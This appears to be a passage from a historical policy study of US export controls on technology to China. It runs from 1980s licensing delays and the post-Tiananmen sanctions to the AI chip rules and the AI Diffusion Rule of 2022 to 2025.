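Officials denied between one and five applications in each of these months. Critics suspected that officials were returning applications to delay or refuse sales without saying so. The share of applications returned fell by two-thirds over the two years, which the Office of Technology Assessment credits to Commerce officials working with exporters to complete their applications.

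In December 1986 the average application took 77 days, but those sent to other agencies or CoCom took more than 200. These referred applications made up about 30 percent of the cases in that quarter. If they averaged 200 days, the rest must have averaged about 24. A company selling a green-zone oscilloscope could expect an answer in a few weeks, while a company selling a more advanced one might wait over half a year.

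Some applications waited much longer, including 134, worth $145 million, that were more than a year old in January 1987. In December 1986, 524 of about 1,300 pending Chinese cases had passed the deadlines in the 1979 Act, and Commerce had referred 461 of those elsewhere. CoCom's queue explains part of the delay, but most of the old cases were in Washington.

The Defense Department played a larger part in delaying Chinese cases than the processing figures indicate. In late 1986 it took 25 days on average to review a Chinese case, and it held only about 5 percent of the value of cases more than 60 days old, while Commerce held about half. But Pentagon reviewers could quickly return a case with a recommendation to refuse it, or with another question for the exporter. Commerce officials who disagreed did not want to refuse the case but were reluctant to approve it, and the time it spent on their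 desks counted as Commerce's.

The law let the Commerce Department approve a sale over the Pentagon's objection unless the secretary of defense appealed to the president. Officials seldom used this procedure, and the interagency committee that was supposed to settle the hardest cases formally reviewed only a handful. As early as March 1983, Commerce had described its China policy as "in difficulty" within the agencies that administered it.

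Some disputes went all the way to the cabinet-level Export Administration Review Board. The HYSHARE 700, the computer that Keyworth wanted to sell to China, went there on 17 January 1983. The participants included the secretaries of commerce, state and defense and the director of the CIA. Few disputes could get that much attention from senior officials, so many stayed unresolved.

Part of the backlog was waiting on exporters, not the government. In the January 1987 sample, exporters had asked officials to hold about 50 cases. In another 97, officials had warned the exporter by letter that they were inclined to refuse, and the exporter had time to reply. Together these cases were worth $111 million.

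The delays probably hurt small firms most. One large company, which accounted for more than 15 percent of the applications over 60 days old, could afford to press its cases in Washington, but a small manufacturer had to hire a consultant or give up. The low refusal rate is a poor measure of how many sales the controls prevented, because it leaves out firms that withdrew, lost the buyer or never applied.

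### Assurances, conditions and diversion

China's written assurance of November 1983 covered only transfers to other countries. Officials relied on conditions in individual licenses to keep computers away from China's own armed forces. They could restrict approval to certain kinds of buyer, require site visits, or limit which Chinese staff had access to the machine. For some powerful computers used in seismic work, they approved a lease instead of a sale, so the American owner kept a right to the equipment.

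These conditions worked best for a few large machines. The Office of Technology Assessment considered how the United States might supervise a supercomputer in China. American technicians would be present around the clock, only Americans would repair it, and no other computer could connect to it by telephone. The office thought these measures would limit unauthorized use but could not rule it out. Supervising several thousand microcomputers this way would have been impractical, because each would have needed its own technician.

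It was also hard to tell a civilian buyer from a military one. All six main Chinese weapons ministries also made civilian goods. The aviation ministry, for example, built both civilian and military aircraft. A Chinese defense commission reviewed requests for foreign technology above a certain price, partly to set priorities, so military needs probably influenced some civilian purchases. During the 1980s Beijing also told underused arms factories to produce for the civilian market, which made civilian and military buyers even harder to distinguish.

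The Office of Technology Assessment assumed that China's military could get imported civilian technology by demanding it. But the office saw no sign that China was choosing imports to fill particular military gaps, as the Soviet Union did. The products China sought had plausible civilian uses, and China needed almost everything.

Its discussion of the controls cites no confirmed case of a Chinese buyer diverting a licensed American product. This is only partly reassuring, because some kinds of diversion are hard to detect. American intelligence might notice the shipment if a factory resold a machine tool to North Korea, but an institute could run a missile calculation at night on a computer licensed for oil exploration without shipping anything.

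Some licenses allowed sales to China's armed forces, so those sales did not involve diversion. In 1984 China bought 24 civilian versions of the Sikorsky Black Hawk helicopter for its military, and in 1985 its navy bought five General Electric turbine engines. Washington also approved the sale of a sophisticated spectrum analyzer to a military hospital.

### What China could do with the technology

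The military value of an export depended heavily on what else the buyer had, as it did with spectrum analyzers. The green zone covered instruments that needed at least 50 milliseconds to calculate 512 lines of a signal's spectrum. Hewlett-Packard's model 3561A took about 170 milliseconds, well inside the zone, although Commerce had recently handled applications for it as if it were outside. The 3562A was about four times as fast as the limit allowed, and Commerce had won approval for some analyzers more than twelve times as fast.

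A navy with such an instrument still has to detect a submarine, identify it, track it, get within range and hit it. The Office of Technology Assessment listed 15 critical technologies with no commercial version, including sonar transducers, passive ranging and weapon guidance. The office's relaxed view of analyzers also depended on whose submarines China might try to find. American submarines and the newest Soviet ones were probably too quiet for China to find even with somewhat better analyzers. China might have a better chance against older Soviet submarines, so Moscow might have to send newer ones to patrol the Chinese coast. Taiwan's few submarines were also old, and could be in danger if China tried to take the island by force.

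China's experience with the British Spey jet engine suggests that even a deliberate transfer of military technology could achieve little for years. Britain gave a Chinese military factory the know-how to make the engine, and both sides considered the project a landmark. By 1987 the factory had still not begun serial production. Chinese industry had trouble processing high-purity metals and making the alloys that modern aircraft need, and know-how for one engine could not make up for that. The United States had not licensed the Spey, so the case is evidence about how well China could absorb technology, not about the effect of American policy. It also casts doubt on the fear that a Chinese factory could copy any advanced machine it bought.

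The largest American military program was meant to avoid this difficulty by supplying finished equipment. In May 1986 Washington approved the sale of 55 sets of electronics, at about $10 million each, to modernize China's F-8 fighter. Each set included a radar, navigation equipment, an air data computer, and a head-up display that put flight information in the pilot's line of sight. The US Air Force ran the program as a sale between governments. Late that year it reportedly signed a contract worth $501 million, with deliveries planned for 1991.

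The F-8 sale could have significantly improved the aircraft that received the equipment, but the 55 sets would have equipped little more than 1 percent of China's fighters. China had more than 4,000, mostly based on old Soviet designs, and much of the fleet could not fight at night or in bad weather. The program ended in the aftermath of June 1989, so its only benefit to China in the 1980s was whatever Chinese engineers learned from working on it.

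Direct arms sales were otherwise small. From 1981 to 1985 American companies delivered about $28 million of military goods to China under commercial licenses, compared with some $500 million to Taiwan. In a separate sale between governments, China bought technology for making artillery shells for about $22 million, though some observers had expected that deal to reach $500 million. China could not afford to buy many weapons and preferred to learn how to make its own. American officials also refused 11.5 percent of arms applications in 1985, compared with less than 1 percent of applications for civilian technology.

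The Office of Technology Assessment worried more about supercomputers than about most civilian products. China had built one, called Galaxy, which was considerably less capable than an American Cray-2 but showed that Chinese scientists could use such a machine. An imported model could have helped them process satellite images, analyze underwater sound, design nuclear weapons and make missiles more accurate. They would have had to write much of the software themselves, and it would have been cruder than American software for years. This was an estimate, because the sale the office analyzed was hypothetical.

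### The 1987 judgment and later evidence

From cases like these, the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that few civilian technologies would make a large difference to China's military in the near term. It found little evidence that imports had so far been a significant factor in the military's modernization. But it expected their combined effect to become noticeable in Chinese arms production by 2000, as workers gained skills and factories improved their quality control. It judged that the existing policy carried "only moderate direct risk" to the United States, and more risk to its allies in East Asia.

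The near-term judgment was well supported, but it was the easier one to make. Most of the products had been in China for less than four years. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Assessment of the Risks and Benefits in the Transfer of Advanced Technology* (1983), China would probably not turn the decade's imports into weapons, tactics and training before the mid-1990s. If that was right, a study in 1987 would have found little military effect even if the policy was unsafe.

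The best-known later inquiry began in June 1998, when the House of Representatives set up a committee of five Republicans and four Democrats under Christopher Cox to investigate technology transfers to China. It dealt mainly with matters other than the 1980s licenses. The committee unanimously approved a classified report that December, and a public version followed in May 1999. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*, published two weeks later, summarizes the findings.

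The committee concluded that China had stolen classified information on seven American nuclear warheads, including the W88, the most advanced small warhead in the American arsenal. It said the thefts gave China design information "on a par with our own" and sped up its work on smaller warheads, which China tested between 1992 and 1996. It traced China's collection of nuclear information to the late 1970s. China's methods included espionage, studying unclassified publications and contact with scientists at American weapons laboratories.

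The committee also found that two American satellite makers, Hughes and Loral, gave China technical information after failed launches of Chinese rockets in the 1990s. It found that they did so without the licenses the law required, and that the information made the rockets more reliable. Engineers can also use what they learn from satellite rockets to build better missiles.

Representative John Spratt, a Democrat on the committee, voted for the report but disputed some of its claims. He called it "a reach" to say that the stolen secrets had put China's design information on a par with America's. He also pointed out that the committee had found a possible gain in the reliability of China's rockets, but none in their range, payload or accuracy. The committee conceded that it was hard to assess how much the thefts had sped up China's program "because so much is unknown". It also reported that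 the United States kept an overwhelming advantage in nuclear forces.

Even if Spratt was too generous to China, the committee's main findings would not show that the licensing policy of the 1980s had failed. Any W88 warhead design information China obtained did not come through licensed exports. The rocket cases came from the 1990s, and the committee complained that the companies had acted without licenses.

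In its finding on computers, the committee warned that if China stole American nuclear test codes and data and ran them on the high-performance computers it had already imported, it might need fewer nuclear tests. This resembles the worry about trajectories in the HYSHARE case, but it was a warning about what China could do. It also suggests that officials who reviewed a computer by itself could easily miss a danger, because the stolen software would make the machine much more useful to weapons designers.

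### Other causes of China's progress

China's nuclear missile force did grow. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had counted two long-range launchers, and the Cox Committee reported as many as two dozen long-range missiles in 1999. But China developed these weapons largely by itself. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that China's strategic programs were virtually closed to imports, and China had given them priority since long before the loosening. The Joint Chiefs also mentioned that China could acquire some foreign technology covertly, which it could have done under any export rules.

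Education was another large source of knowledge for China, and it required no product export license. By 1987 about 17,000 Chinese students and scholars were at American universities, most of them in science or engineering. The Office of Technology Assessment thought their education was arguably the most important contribution anyone was making to China's technical abilities. American and European companies also twice submitted proposals for communications satellites, and Chinese officials gained considerable technical information from the proposals without buying a satellite.

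Japan exported twice as much to China as the United States did, and foreign firms could offer equivalent products in most of the controlled fields. If an American company got a license in 1985 and sold an instrument that a Japanese rival would otherwise have supplied, the loosening changed who made the sale but did little for China's army. Most of China's economic growth up to 1987 came from Beijing's relaxation of its own economic controls rather than from imports.

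To isolate the effect of the American policy, we would need to know what China obtained that it would not have obtained under the 1979 rules. Advanced computers are the most likely candidates, because American firms were strong in them and CoCom restricted their competitors too. But the license figures are also most misleading for computers, because so little of the approved exports, by value, ever reached China.

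## How the loosening stopped in 1989

Before the Beijing protests, the Reagan administration had already paused the loosening once, in October 1987, because of Chinese missiles in Iran. It lifted the pause less than five months later, and CoCom kept easing its controls on China until early 1989.

### The Silkworm pause of 1987–1988

American officials said China had sold Iran Silkworm anti-ship missiles, which Iran was using against shipping in the Persian Gulf during its war with Iraq. In mid-October 1987 one apparently hit a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and the attack injured 18 crew members. On 22 October the administration stopped raising the technical level of the goods China could buy.

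Beijing denied selling the missiles. Its official news agency called the American decision "not reasonable at all" and said export controls had nothing to do with the Gulf, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sanctions Unreasonable, China Says*. Iran's ambassador in Beijing supported the denial, saying his country had captured its Silkworms from Iraq.

The pause took away little that China already had. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Steps Up Pressure for China Sanctions* reported in June 1989 that sales of advanced computers had slowed but not reversed.

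China made its first concession within two weeks. On 3 November it assured Michael Armacost, an under secretary of state visiting Beijing, that it would take measures to prevent the "diversion" of Silkworms to Iran. A Chinese spokesman then said China had stopped selling the missile abroad, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987). Secretary of State George Shultz lifted the suspension on 8 March 1988, while China's foreign minister was in Washington.

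Shultz settled for a narrow promise. The Los Angeles Times' *Chinese Indicate OK of Iran Arms Ban* reported that China had given assurances about Silkworm missiles and qualified support for a United Nations arms embargo on Iran. But American intelligence officials said China had sent Iran another $200 million of weapons that January and had agreed to send at least $400 million more. China could meet the American demand and still keep most of its arms trade with Iran, which probably helps explain why the dispute ended so quickly.

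### The suspensions after 4 June

Chinese troops crushed the protests in Beijing on the night of 3–4 June 1989. On 5 June, President George Bush suspended all government and commercial weapons sales to China, as well as visits between American and Chinese military leaders.

Bush left civilian trade alone. When reporters asked about economic sanctions, he said he did not want to hurt the Chinese people and believed that commercial contacts had helped create the demand for freedom (*George H.W. Bush, Press Conference, June 5, 1989*). He preferred to act against the army because it was using force.

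On 20 June Bush also suspended high-level meetings between the two governments. The White House's *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on United States Sanctions Against the Chinese* (1989) called this a response to reprisals against people who had called for democracy. The United States sought to delay new loans to China from the World Bank and similar lenders. But Bush secretly sent his national security adviser to Beijing in early July, and again in December. The administration maintained that these visits did not end the suspension.

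The administration also made two less visible decisions on dual-use technology: it adopted a policy of refusing exports to China's armed forces and police, and it stopped supporting further easing for China in CoCom. In October 1989 CoCom cancelled its plans for more easing but left the green zone as it was. *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC*, a chapter of the House Select Committee's report (the Cox Report), is the main account of these decisions. The chapter cites a Commerce Department background paper for them, so the account comes from the department that ran the licensing.

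### Section 902 and its waivers

Congress's first restrictions were on satellites. In 1988 Reagan had approved a plan to let China launch American-built communications satellites on Chinese rockets, and after the crackdown Bush suspended the licenses for three of them. On 21 November 1989 Congress barred officials from reinstating those licenses or approving new ones. The president could lift the ban by reporting progress on political reform in China or by finding that a license was in the national interest. Bush made the national-interest finding four weeks later.

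The broader sanctions became law on 16 February 1990 in the Foreign Relations Authorization Act for 1990 and 1991, *Public Law 101-246* (1990). Section 902 suspended exports of arms, police equipment, nuclear goods and satellites for launch on Chinese rockets. It also stopped the government from insuring new American investments in China or funding new trade and development projects there.

Much of this repeated what Bush had already done. In Section 901, Congress listed nine of his measures and commended him for them. Section 902 made several of them law, so he could no longer drop them without giving Congress a reason.

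The president could end a suspension by reporting to Congress that China had made progress on a program of political reform, including in Tibet. The program had to include an end to martial law and executions, the release of political prisoners, more respect for human rights and a freer flow of information. He could also end it by reporting that doing so was in the national interest, which required no change in China and no vote in Congress. Nuclear exports were harder to restore, because the president also had to certify that China was not helping other countries acquire nuclear explosives.

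Section 902 also required the president to negotiate in CoCom for a halt to any easing of controls on China, including bulk licenses and higher technical limits below which exporters needed no permission. But he had to oppose higher limits for only six months, until mid-August 1990, or less if he made one of the two reports sooner.

Section 902 did not require the president to withdraw the preferential treatment that China already enjoyed in CoCom. Section 901 came closest, with a nonbinding recommendation that, if repression deepened, he consult the other CoCom members about reviewing "the current favorable treatment" of high-technology exports to China. Members of Congress evidently knew about the preferential treatment and chose not to end it.

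### Satellites and arms

According to the Congressional Research Service, Bush's first waiver, on 19 December 1989, covered the three suspended satellites and was worth about $300 million to American firms. Two of the satellites were for the Australian company Aussat, and the third was Asiasat. On 30 April 1991, Bush reissued the waiver for the Aussat satellites under section 902 and issued another for Freja, a Swedish satellite.

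At the same time, because of concerns about the spread of weapons technology, he refused to let firms export American parts for Dong Fang Hong 3, a communications satellite that China was building for itself. A White House official told the Los Angeles Times that no specific incident had prompted the refusal (*Bush Bars U.S. Export to China of Satellite Gear*). Seventeen months later, Bush waived the restrictions for six projects, including Dong Fang Hong 3 (*Message to the Congress on Trade With China*, 1992).

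The arms ban was stricter, but Washington made exceptions to it too. On 7 July 1989, about a month after the ban began, the State Department allowed Boeing to sell China four 757 airliners. The ban had covered the planes because China could have converted their navigation systems to military use.

The program to modernize China's F-8 fighter was the most important test of the ban. About 40 Chinese officers had been working on it in the United States, at the contractor Grumman and at an air force base in Ohio, when the Pentagon told them to stop reporting for work. The Pentagon still hoped to save the program, and Henry Rowen, an assistant secretary of defense, set out the plan for doing so in a secret memo of 11 August, *Update on China FMS Suspension* (1989).

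China had to make a payment by 1 September, or its arms programs with the US government would end for lack of funds. A Pentagon team was about to fly to Beijing to persuade the Chinese to pay. The team would explain that the president's decision prevented deliveries from restarting, but it could promise that Chinese engineers would take some part in the F-8 work once the money arrived. Rowen wrote that the United States "also does not want to see these programs terminated". The officers went back to work in the autumn.

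China then ended the program itself. In May 1990 the Pentagon confirmed that Beijing would not go beyond the development phase. Neither government gave a reason. Defense industry and diplomatic sources told the Los Angeles Times that China had long worried about the cost (*China Cancels U.S. Deal for Modernizing F-8 Jet*, 1990). One specialist said overruns could reach 35 to 40 percent, or as much as $200 million on a $550 million program. An Asian diplomat believed Grumman had also struggled to fit its electronics into the fighter's nose. Other sources suspected the reasons were Chinese internal politics and waning interest in business with the United States.

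The suspension probably made these problems worse, because it interrupted the work and gave opponents in Beijing an argument against relying on an American supplier. But the United States was trying to keep the program going when China pulled out, so American sanctions did not directly end it.

In December 1992 the State Department said it would deliver military goods that China had paid for before June 1989. They reportedly included electronics for F-8 fighters, equipment for making munitions, four anti-submarine torpedoes and two radars. This settled old orders without reopening the arms trade. In 1997 the Congressional Research Service still listed the suspension of arms sales as in effect.

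### Computers

Bush's suspensions did not cover ordinary computers for civilian buyers. In August 1989, two months after the crackdown, the Commerce Department removed controls on laptops and more powerful desktop machines because many countries outside CoCom were already exporting similar ones. According to *U.S. Adds Laptop Computers to Listing Of Products That Can Be Sold*, a news report reprinted by Tech Insider, military versions would remain banned from shipment to the Soviet bloc and China. The decision therefore seems to have helped Chinese buyers as well as Soviet ones.

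Powerful computers became harder to sell to China in 1991 for a different reason, the spread of missile technology. On 27 May the White House said it would refuse licenses for high-speed computers that China could use to test missiles, and would grant no new satellite waivers. A month later the State Department found that two Chinese companies had spread missile technology. The United States had accused Chinese state companies of supplying Pakistan with technology for the M-11, a short-range ballistic missile.

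These sanctions lasted until March 1992, by which time China had promised in writing to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among supplier countries to limit exports of missile technology. By December Bush's administration was considering a license for a Cray Y-MP2 supercomputer, over the objections of the Pentagon and the government's arms control agency. Washington eventually approved the sale. In 1987, before the crackdown, the Office of Technology Assessment had treated the export of a different supercomputer model to China as hypothetical.

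Under President Bill Clinton, the United States continued to impose sanctions on China while easing other controls. In August 1993 the State Department found that China's aerospace ministry had again been involved in spreading missile technology, and imposed new sanctions on exports of missile-related goods. That December the Commerce Department let firms ship computers of up to 67 million theoretical operations per second to China and other controlled destinations without a validated license.

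### A freeze or a rollback?

| Area | What happened after June 1989 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Country group | China stayed in group V | No change |
| Green zone | CoCom kept it but cancelled further easing for China | Freeze |
| Nuclear cooperation | Bush took no further steps to carry out an agreement of 1985 | Freeze |
| Dual-use exports to the army and police | The administration adopted a policy of refusal | Rollback |
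| Police equipment | Congress suspended licenses | Rollback |
| Arms | Bush suspended sales and deliveries, with later exceptions | Rollback |
| Satellites for launch on Chinese rockets | Bush suspended licenses, then granted waivers by project | Temporary rollback |

The Congressional Research Service's chronology records no change in China's country group between November 1983 and CoCom's end in March 1994. A new general license from 1994 also suggests that Washington had not moved China back to group Y, because the license covered exports to groups Q, W and Y but still named China separately.

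Most licenses that firms already held also seem to have survived. The list of Bush's measures in section 901 includes the suspension of licenses for satellites, but no general cancellation of licenses for dual-use goods.

The policy on military and police buyers was a reversal, because the 1983 regulation had allowed exports to military users. Under the new policy, officials would presumably have refused the spectrum analyzer they had once approved for a Chinese military hospital. Yet in 1997 the Congressional Research Service was still quoting the 1983 passage as current. The administration apparently changed how it decided applications without rewriting the regulation, so an exporter who relied on the published text could have been misled.

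Suppose that early in 1990 an American firm has orders for the same green-zone computer from a civilian hospital, an army institute and a city police department in China. The hospital can probably still buy it after the same quick review as before the crackdown, but the institute and the police department cannot. If the hospital then wants a new model slightly above the green zone's limit, other agencies have to review the sale. Before June 1989 the firm could have hoped that CoCom would soon raise the limit, but now it has no reason to expect that.

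In May 1990 Bush told reporters that the sanctions "remain basically unchanged", according to *The President's News Conference* (1990). The main bans were unchanged on paper, but by then his administration had allowed the satellite launches, the Boeing sale and the return of the Chinese officers. Bush had also waived a ban on Export-Import Bank support for trade with China on the day he signed it into law.

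For civilian technology, then, Washington froze China's preferential treatment but did not freeze its access, because CoCom kept removing controls for all destinations.

### How China lost its advantage

The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, and communist governments across Eastern Europe lost power. In May 1990 Bush approved a proposal to cut CoCom's controls sharply. CoCom's members accepted most of it in June. They removed 30 items from the industrial list, partly freed another 12 and agreed to replace the list with a shorter "core list".

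According to the House Select Committee, the June meeting eliminated or significantly reduced the differences between what China could buy under the green line and what other controlled countries could buy. China benefited from the general easing, but CoCom gave it no further preferential treatment.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that China could buy computers rated up to 60 and the Soviet Union up to 10, giving China an advantage of 50. If CoCom raises the limit for every controlled country to 50, China's limit stays at 60 but its advantage falls to 10. If CoCom instead raises the general limit to 70, China can buy better computers than before but no longer has any advantage over the Soviet Union.

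Section 902 still required Bush to oppose higher limits for China when CoCom met in June. His administration may have read the clause as covering only special treatment for China, not changes for every destination, though the wording makes no such distinction. The timing may also have reduced the conflict, since a major revision of the American regulations took effect only in September 1991, long after the six months had expired.

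European opinion had moved against special treatment for China. A National Academies panel visited five West European countries in spring 1990 and reported its findings in *Panel Foreign Fact-Finding Mission Reports*. The Europeans it met no longer considered a Soviet-led invasion credible. Many wanted to supply the Soviet Union with technology, especially for telephone networks, to help its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, restructure the economy.

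A British electronics trade group told the panel that Eastern Europe could no longer be considered more threatening than China. It had asked the British government to treat the Soviet Union and its allies the same way it treated China. A French official had privately suggested something similar in 1983.

British officials disliked applying different controls to different communist countries, although they admitted that Britain did so for China. They expected to review that policy with the allies once the core list was ready. French officials accepted different controls in theory but worried about the politics, because they did not want the West to appear to be encouraging the collapse of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance.

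CoCom then began to treat Eastern Europe more favorably than China. In December 1991 it adopted criteria for taking countries off its list of controlled destinations, and in May 1992 it removed Hungary, which it had treated less favorably than China three years earlier. China remained on the list with Russia until CoCom ended.

Chinese buyers still gained from each round of general easing. Early in 1994, a controversial shipment of gas turbine engines worth as much as $2 billion went to China under a general license. CoCom's members also agreed that January to ease controls on fiber optics and advanced telecommunications equipment for both China and the former Soviet Union.

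CoCom ended on 31 March 1994. Its members kept the existing control lists, but each government decided for itself which sales to allow. The successor agreement, which took effect in 1996, gave no member a veto over another's exports. An American official later said that the new agreement's members had agreed verbally on four countries of concern: Iran, Iraq, North Korea and Libya. China stayed under joint review until CoCom ended, so there was never a test of the 1987 warning that the allies might refuse to restore the review once it was lifted.

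### Repression, weapons sales and the fading Soviet threat

The timing leaves little doubt that the Tiananmen crackdown stopped the loosening. CoCom was still easing controls on China until early 1989. Bush suspended arms sales the day after the killings, and CoCom cancelled its plans for further easing in October.

Repression is a weaker explanation for why the preferential treatment never started growing again. Bush was making exceptions to the sanctions by July 1989, and the legal duty to oppose higher limits ended in August 1990. Some reluctance to reward Beijing surely remained, and section 902 still required the president to negotiate against further easing. But Bush could have ended that requirement with a national-interest report, as he did for satellites.

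Chinese weapons sales caused the pause of 1987, but Shultz ended it 15 months before the crackdown. The missile sanctions of 1991 and 1993 came after the loosening had stopped. Because of them, Washington refused particular goods, such as fast computers and satellite parts, and dropped some of these refusals when China gave assurances. The Congressional Research Service describes the spread of weapons as the most important issue in relations with China by the early 1990s, so the issue probably also made new concessions harder to defend.

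The fading Soviet threat came too late to explain the decisions of June 1989. The Berlin Wall was still standing, and Bush was calling the relationship with China "vital". He may have felt freer to punish Beijing because tension with Moscow was already falling, but he did not give this as a reason. The change in Eastern Europe mattered more later, when it led directly to the general easing of 1990. By then the argument for China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union had little force, so there was no longer a strong strategic reason to restore China's lead.

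The crackdown best explains why the loosening stopped, while China's loss of its special position is best explained by the end of the Cold War. Without the crackdown, the easing of 1990 would still have narrowed the gap between China and Eastern Europe, though CoCom might also have raised the limits for China. Had Eastern Europe not changed, China would probably have kept its advantage over the Soviet Union after the crackdown, even with the green zone frozen.

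### How China responded

At first, China tried to keep its arms programs going. Rowen wrote that the Chinese had sought face-to-face talks about them ever since the suspension. When the Pentagon offered to send a team, they accepted immediately and issued visas the next day.

Sanctions appear to have affected China's promises about weapons proliferation more than its conduct. China gave assurances about Silkworm missiles in 1987 and about missile technology in 1992, but in 1993 the United States concluded that it had again sent M-11 equipment to Pakistan. There is less evidence that the technology controls changed how Beijing treated its critics. Bush justified his waivers on grounds of national interest, not reform in China.

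In March 1990, China also raised its military budget by 15 percent, to $6.2 billion. The Heritage Foundation's *The Case for Cautiously Resuming Washington-Beijing Military Ties* called the increase a "Tiananmen Square pay-off" and linked it to the leadership's worries about the army, so it may not have been an attempt to replace lost American help.

The events of 1989 may plausibly have led China to rely on its own technology, but the cancellation of the F-8 program is weak evidence that they did, because rising costs could explain it equally well. China had good reason to distrust American suppliers after its officers were locked out of an American factory. But it had preferred to make its own weapons long before 1989, and in the years after the crackdown it continued to seek American satellite parts and a supercomputer. Showing that the sanctions caused a turn to self-reliance would require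 Chinese planning papers or budgets from the time that linked particular domestic programs to the loss of American supplies.

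## How access to AI chips has been sorted by country since 2022

The United States kept its own licensing system after CoCom ended, and since October 2022 it has used that system to control who can buy advanced AI chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules. They also cover many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, so Washington can block the shipment of an Nvidia chip from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in China.

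### Country groups and company headquarters

During the Cold War each country belonged to one lettered group, but today a country can be in several at once, including both a trusted group and a suspect one.

| Country group | Basis | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A:5 and A:6 | Eligible for certain exceptions to licensing | Japan and Britain (A:5), Israel and Singapore (A:6) |
| D:1 | National security concerns | China, Russia |
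| D:4 | Concerns about missile technology | Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates, Israel |
| D:5 | US arms embargo | China, Russia, Iran |

The first chip controls, in October 2022, targeted China. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended them to country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for countries that were also in A:5 or A:6. Exporters therefore needed a license to send advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates but not to Israel, although both are in D:4.

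The 2023 controls also depended on who owned the buyer. Exporters needed a license to sell to any company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country, even if the chips were going to Germany. Without this test, a Chinese company could have avoided the country-based restrictions by buying through a subsidiary abroad.

### How the rules measure a chip

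The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP. It multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, can perform about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A chip usually runs about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so its TPP is about the same at either length.

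The 2022 rule restricted chips that reached 4,800 on this scale and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower connections. In 2023 the Bureau dropped the connection speed from the test and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density measure was meant to catch smaller chips that a buyer could combine into a powerful system.

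Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. Its TPP was 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400 above which chips needed a license even at a fairly low density. Chips between 1,600 and 2,400 needed one only if their density reached 3.2, and the H20's chip, at 814 square millimetres, had a density of 2.9. But the H20 had very fast memory, which neither measure counted. Fast memory matters a great deal when a trained model answers users' questions, so the H20 was more useful for that work than one would expect from its TPP.

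### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule that would have required a license to send advanced chips to any country. The Bureau argued that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips, and that even a trusted buyer in an allied country posed some risk of theft or diversion. It also accepted that the world could not gain the full benefits of AI unless reliable foreign buyers could get large numbers of chips.

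Officials would treat an application according to the destination, the amount of computing power and the security measures the buyer accepted. Commentators described the destinations as three tiers.

| Tier | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States, Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan | No cap for companies with headquarters in these places |
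| 2 | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the Gulf monarchies | A cap for each country, with separate routes for small orders and approved companies |
| 3 | Macau and the D:5 countries, including China and Russia | Presumption of denial |

The general cap for a Tier 2 country was 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. Small orders did not count toward the cap. According to the summary site PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains*, a single buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, under a license exception. That was enough for most universities and many companies. The Biden administration also offered to double the cap for governments that agreed to align their export controls and security standards with its own.

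Companies that wanted more could apply to become validated end users, a status that let them receive chips without a license for each shipment. A national validated end user could install chips in one Tier 2 country up to a limit that was set to rise to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. Universal status was only for companies from Tier 1 countries. They had to keep at least 75 percent of their total AI computing power in Tier 1 countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any one Tier 2 country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.

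The rule restricted how many chips Tier 2 buyers could own, but it gave large American companies considerable room to build data centers in the same countries. For example, an American cloud company with universal status that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could have put 250,000 in Tier 2 countries, with up to 70,000 in any one of them. It could have installed more chips in the United Arab Emirates than the general cap allowed for everyone else there combined.

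Approved companies had to meet security conditions. The regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile still required applicants in August 2026 to have a credible plan or proven record on physical security, cybersecurity and staff screening, and no ties to military or military-intelligence users. The rule's other new control covered the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced models whose developers kept the weights private.

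The Bureau said the rule would leave the vast majority of AI technology alone. In its comments on the rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade group, called this "simply incorrect" and objected to "a country-by-country quota system" that covered mainstream products regardless of their intended use (SIA, 2025). The association's members stood to lose sales, but it had a point about how many products the rule reached. The exception for small orders weakens its case, since an order for a few hundred chips would not have counted against the national quota.

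### Withdrawal without a replacement

The law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) predicted in January that the concerns behind the rule would continue to motivate officials under Donald Trump. But on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the rule. The department said the rule would have stifled innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

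The department did this by making an announcement and telling enforcement officials not to apply the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records this instruction and the department's promise of a formal notice and a replacement. The rule stayed in the regulations until its formal rescission eighteen months later.

The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 headquarters test for the most advanced chips into the part of the regulations that officials later stopped enforcing, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. As a result, an exporter could argue that it no longer needed a license to sell those chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

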